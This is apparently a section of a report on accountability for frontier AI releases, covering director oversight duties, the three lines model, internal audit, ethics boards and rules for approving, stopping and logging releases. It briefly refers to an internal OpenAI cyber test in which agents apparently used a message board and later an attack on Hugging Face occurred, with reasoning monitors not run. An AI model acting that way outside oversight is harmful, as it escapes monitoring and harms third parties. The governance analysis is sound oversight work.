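Stockholders can claim either that the directors never made a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both claims require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Boeing's stockholders lost their second case in August 2026 partly because the board had been receiving safety reports.

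Stockholders also face practical obstacles. The claim belongs to the company, so they usually have to show that most of the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. They must also describe specific failures before they can question witnesses, so they rely on internal documents such as board minutes. In 2025, Delaware narrowed their right to demand these documents. Any damages normally go to the company, and people harmed by a model cannot bring the claim unless they own shares.

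The July attack shows how a serious failure could occur without a breach of this duty. OpenAI has a board committee that receives safety briefings, so a claim that its directors had set up no system would probably fail. If the warnings of May and June never reached the directors, they did not knowingly ignore them. A Delaware judge held in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that officers have a similar duty within their own areas, but a stockholder would again have to prove bad faith. An honest misjudgement about whether to stop a test is unlikely to count as bad faith.

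SB 53 may make these suits slightly easier. Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for failing to monitor illegal conduct than for failing to foresee a business risk. A large developer that breaks its own safety policy may now also be breaking California law, whereas before SB 53 it had often broken only a promise. Its directors therefore have a stronger reason to find out whether employees follow the policy.

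As a large stockholder in OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation could in principle bring such a claim against the Group's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be deciding whether the Foundation should sue them.

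## Which designs would keep responsibility clear?

A developer could make responsibility much clearer by naming one person who is accountable for each release and holding the release until that person approves it in writing. Most published proposals start instead with who manages a risk, who checks those people, and who tells the board whether the checks work.

### Three lines

The *three lines model*, which became popular in banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, divides risk management into three lines. The first line does the work that creates the risk and has to manage that risk. The second line gives the first line specialist help and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, examines both and reports to the board. The four roles in the EU's Code follow much the same pattern, with the board as the fourth role.

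Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). His first line runs from the research lead in charge of a project up to one executive, such as the chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting that top job between two people because this can dilute responsibility. In the second line, a chief risk officer is the single point of accountability for how the company manages risk. Lawyers belong in the second line if they only advise, but in the first if they are responsible for making sure the company complies.

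Schuett wants the model to close gaps such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. This may have happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI. A working second line would have given both teams the same place to report the risk, and auditors could later have checked whether anyone had followed up.

In a 2015 survey of about 14,500 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he cites covers only internal audit. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics add that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett concludes that how a company sets up the model probably matters more than the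 model itself.

### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett (2023) argues for the third line in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. If the board hears that a new model is below a dangerous threshold, the auditors might add that the company never tested one of the relevant skills, or that the people who built the model also interpreted the results. They could also sit in on meetings and read documents to see whether staff follow the company's safety framework or only complete the paperwork.

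Large technology companies already had audit teams in 2022, but these often neglected AI's risks to society, and smaller laboratories usually had none. Schuett accepts that auditors would slow decisions and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors can examine: the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the governance that decides on releases and overrides. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss a great deal. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it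 had not repaired known flaws in its software. At OpenAI, a systems audit might have found that nobody was running the reasoning monitors on the cyber tests.

Audits are hard to schedule because major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent ones after serious incidents, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected events. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This seems the best of their options for a frontier developer, since the most sensitive material can stay with employees.

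*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also proposes a fully external check, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. That is a different question from whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has quite this task.

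Reading a company's framework is a poor substitute for an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 no marks for having a committee that advises management on risk, although the company's framework describes a governance board of four senior officials who review safety protocols. The graders may have thought that this board oversees decisions rather than advising on them. An auditor could ask the board's members what they had done.

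### Designing an ethics board

An ethics board is a group, often with outside members, that a company sets up to promote ethical behaviour. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources.

Two failures show why these choices matter. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the advisory board's eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

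An internal board learns about problems more easily, but management or the directors can disband it. An external board's decisions can be made binding by contract, although a company willing to pay for breaking the contract could still ignore them. Schuett and colleagues found only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts. They suggest letting directors override an ethics board only by a majority at least as large as the ethics board's own. If eight of its ten members voted against a release, at least 80 percent of the directors would have to vote to override them.

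Voting rules can determine the outcome of a case before anyone discusses it. If a ten-member board needs a majority of all its members and only six attend, one dissenter can prevent any decision. Failing to decide is safe only if a release cannot go ahead without the board's approval.

The paper also recommends that members lose their seats only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how they judged a case. By that standard, the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are poorly protected, since the chief executive or a designee can decline to reappoint them each year.

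### What experts agreed on in 2023

Several of these ideas had broad support early on. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 possible practices. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55.4 percent) replied.

| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Number who answered |
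|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team reporting to the board | 86.3% | 51 |
| Two people for critical development and deployment decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |

These figures look less impressive beside the average for all 50 practices, which was 85.2 percent. The researchers chose the experts themselves and did not ask them for reasons, and 25 respondents worked at AI developers. The survey's statements were also abstract, so someone could agree that a developer needs a board risk committee without saying whether the committee should be able to stop a release.

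When the survey came out, the developers did not appear to have internal audit teams, board risk committees or chief risk officers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since created board committees that oversee safety, so it is now more useful to ask what rules those committees should work under.

### Rules for a single decision

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks which person or body would be accountable for deploying a system despite a serious warning, and does not accept "the organisation" as an answer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee, so an outsider cannot tell which of them approved a particular model. Naming the approver in the model's safety documentation would make this clear.

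A company can require a second signature and still have a single decision-maker if the two people confirm different things. The decision-maker confirms that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the second signer confirms that the required reviews took place, so each can be held responsible for a different mistake.

The person named as responsible for a decision must also have thought about it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls on developers to list the decisions they will never leave to AI agents, such as whether to start a large training run or shut down an agent. It also calls on them to explain how they stop human approvers from rubber-stamping an agent's proposal, and to disclose any case in which an agent made one of the listed decisions.

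By default, no model should be released without a recorded approval. The record would state the exact version of the model, who may use it, what risk remains and why the decision-maker accepts that risk. A new version or a wider group of users would need a new approval. This need not add much paperwork. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulation, including the EU's, already requires developers to give their reasons for deploying a model.

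*Who Can Say No?* also points to rocket launches, where a controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Developers should copy this with some care, because each launch station has its own instruments, whereas safety reviewers often read the same uncertain evidence. Giving every reviewer a final veto would hold up many safe models. A better rule is that any reviewer can stop a release until a higher body lifts the stop in writing, with reasons. The reviewer then doesn't have to win the argument immediately, and the release stays stopped if the higher body doesn't respond.

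This only works if everyone knows which body ranks higher, so the company needs a written order of precedence. At OpenAI, it might rise from the on-call responder to the chief executive, then the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), then the full board. A stop should outrank an approval from the same level, and restarting should take more authority than stopping. Under that rule, the people who repaired OpenAI's software server in July could not have restarted the cyber tests by themselves.

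Each body should have a public charter that states its members, its quorum, which decisions need its consent and who can overrule it. Publishing this information would not help a competitor build a model. At OpenAI, it would show whether a release can go ahead when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does nothing.

A committee also needs a few analysts and a lawyer of its own. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends separate managers for development and testing, which would help the analysts get honest evidence. The committee needs a lawyer because the disputes over GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.3-Codex were partly about whether the rules required a review or a safeguard. In both cases, people inside the company that wanted to release the model answered that question.

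Finally, the company should publish a log of delays, refusals and overrides. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, warns that a committee can meet without any record that it ever changed a deployment decision. The public learned of the SSC's two formal requests for delay only because its chair testified in a lawsuit. The log should also include conditions that a committee imposed before approving a model, since a good committee may rarely need to refuse one.

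### One page for a joint release

Suppose a cloud partner wants to build a developer's new model into its own products. The two companies could agree on the following page, which assumes that each has a board safety committee.

| Duty | Who holds it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Both companies | These rules cover any use by people outside the two test teams, including small trials, early versions and major updates. |
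| Supplying the model | One named executive at the developer | Signs an approval for a specific version and use. Until then, the developer keeps the partner's product teams locked out. |
| Offering it to users | One named executive at the partner | Signs a separate approval for each product. |
| Evidence | Each company's testers | Write separate reports and send them to the joint board and their own managers at the same time. |
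| Consent | Joint board: two members from each company and an independent chair | Four of the five must consent in writing within ten working days. Silence means no. |
| Disputes over scope | The joint board's own lawyer | Decides in writing whether a case needs review. Until then, it does. |
| Precedence | The two board safety committees | Either can stop the joint release. Lifting the joint board's refusal takes both. |
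| Caution | Either company | Can delay, restrict or withdraw the model without the other's consent. |
| Emergencies | The duty officer at either company | Can suspend the model at once. Restarting needs both executives' signatures and the joint board's consent. |
| Records | The joint board's secretary | Sends each decision to both safety committees the same day and publishes a summary every quarter. |

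A joint release needs four of the five votes, so either company's two members can block it together, but a single objector cannot. A refusal applies only to the joint release. If it also stopped the developer from releasing the model alone, a partner could use a safety vote to hold back a competing product. The drawback is that a developer could release the model alone after a refusal, though the quarterly summary would show that it had.

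The page would have made Microsoft's 2022 test in India a clear breach. Microsoft could not have argued that a small trial of an early version fell outside the rules, and the OpenAI staff who advised against the test could have asked their duty officer to suspend it. But if Bing's engineers already had a working copy of the model, the page could not have physically stopped them from running the test.

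This design would probably have worked better against the confusion over GPT-4's three features. Directors would have received the Deployment Safety Board's decisions on the day it made them, so they would not have had to rely on Sam Altman's account. For GPT-4 Turbo, a remark that the company's lawyers saw no need for a review would not have been enough to skip one, because only the joint board's lawyer could waive it.

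The July attack on Hugging Face would still have happened, because it came from a test inside OpenAI that involved no release and no partner. If OpenAI had had the same restart rule in its own procedures, somebody outside the repair team might have asked about the message board before signing. But the rule would not have changed the advice of 27 June to let the test continue.

### Delay, paperwork, secrets and a determined chief executive

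These rules would slow some releases. Ten working days is about an eighth of the 110 days between major models, although the joint board could read test results as they arrived. Schuett concedes that an audit might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4. The rules can exempt urgent changes that only make a model safer, as the "caution" row does. This is a better reply to concerns about delay than Schuett's argument that haste can be expensive too. He cites Google's chatbot Bard, whose mistakes in a public demonstration cut Alphabet's market value by $100 billion, but a review of severe risks would not check a demonstration for factual errors.

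Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A tired executive can sign ten approvals in an afternoon without considering any of them, and the log will still look good. It would help a little if approvers wrote down their own view before reading the recommendation. Auditors could also trace what happened after old security alerts instead of counting completed forms. But approvers can still fill in a form without thinking, and a company that cares only about passing audits will learn what the auditors look for.

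Confidentiality is easier to protect, but restricting what outsiders see also limits what they can vouch for. Gomez and colleagues describe tiers of access in which only the company's own auditors see the most sensitive files. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, for example, relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, not on inspecting the sensitive evidence. This is less of a problem for a public log, which can leave out technical details and report a flaw after engineers have fixed it.

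A chief executive could still get around these safeguards by appointing friendlier reviewers, cutting the review budget or ignoring the reviewers. Written rules would at least make it harder to pass off a skipped review as a misunderstanding. If the rules were in the developer's published framework, California could also penalise a breach. Any further enforcement would require directors who were willing to dismiss the chief executive and able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days.
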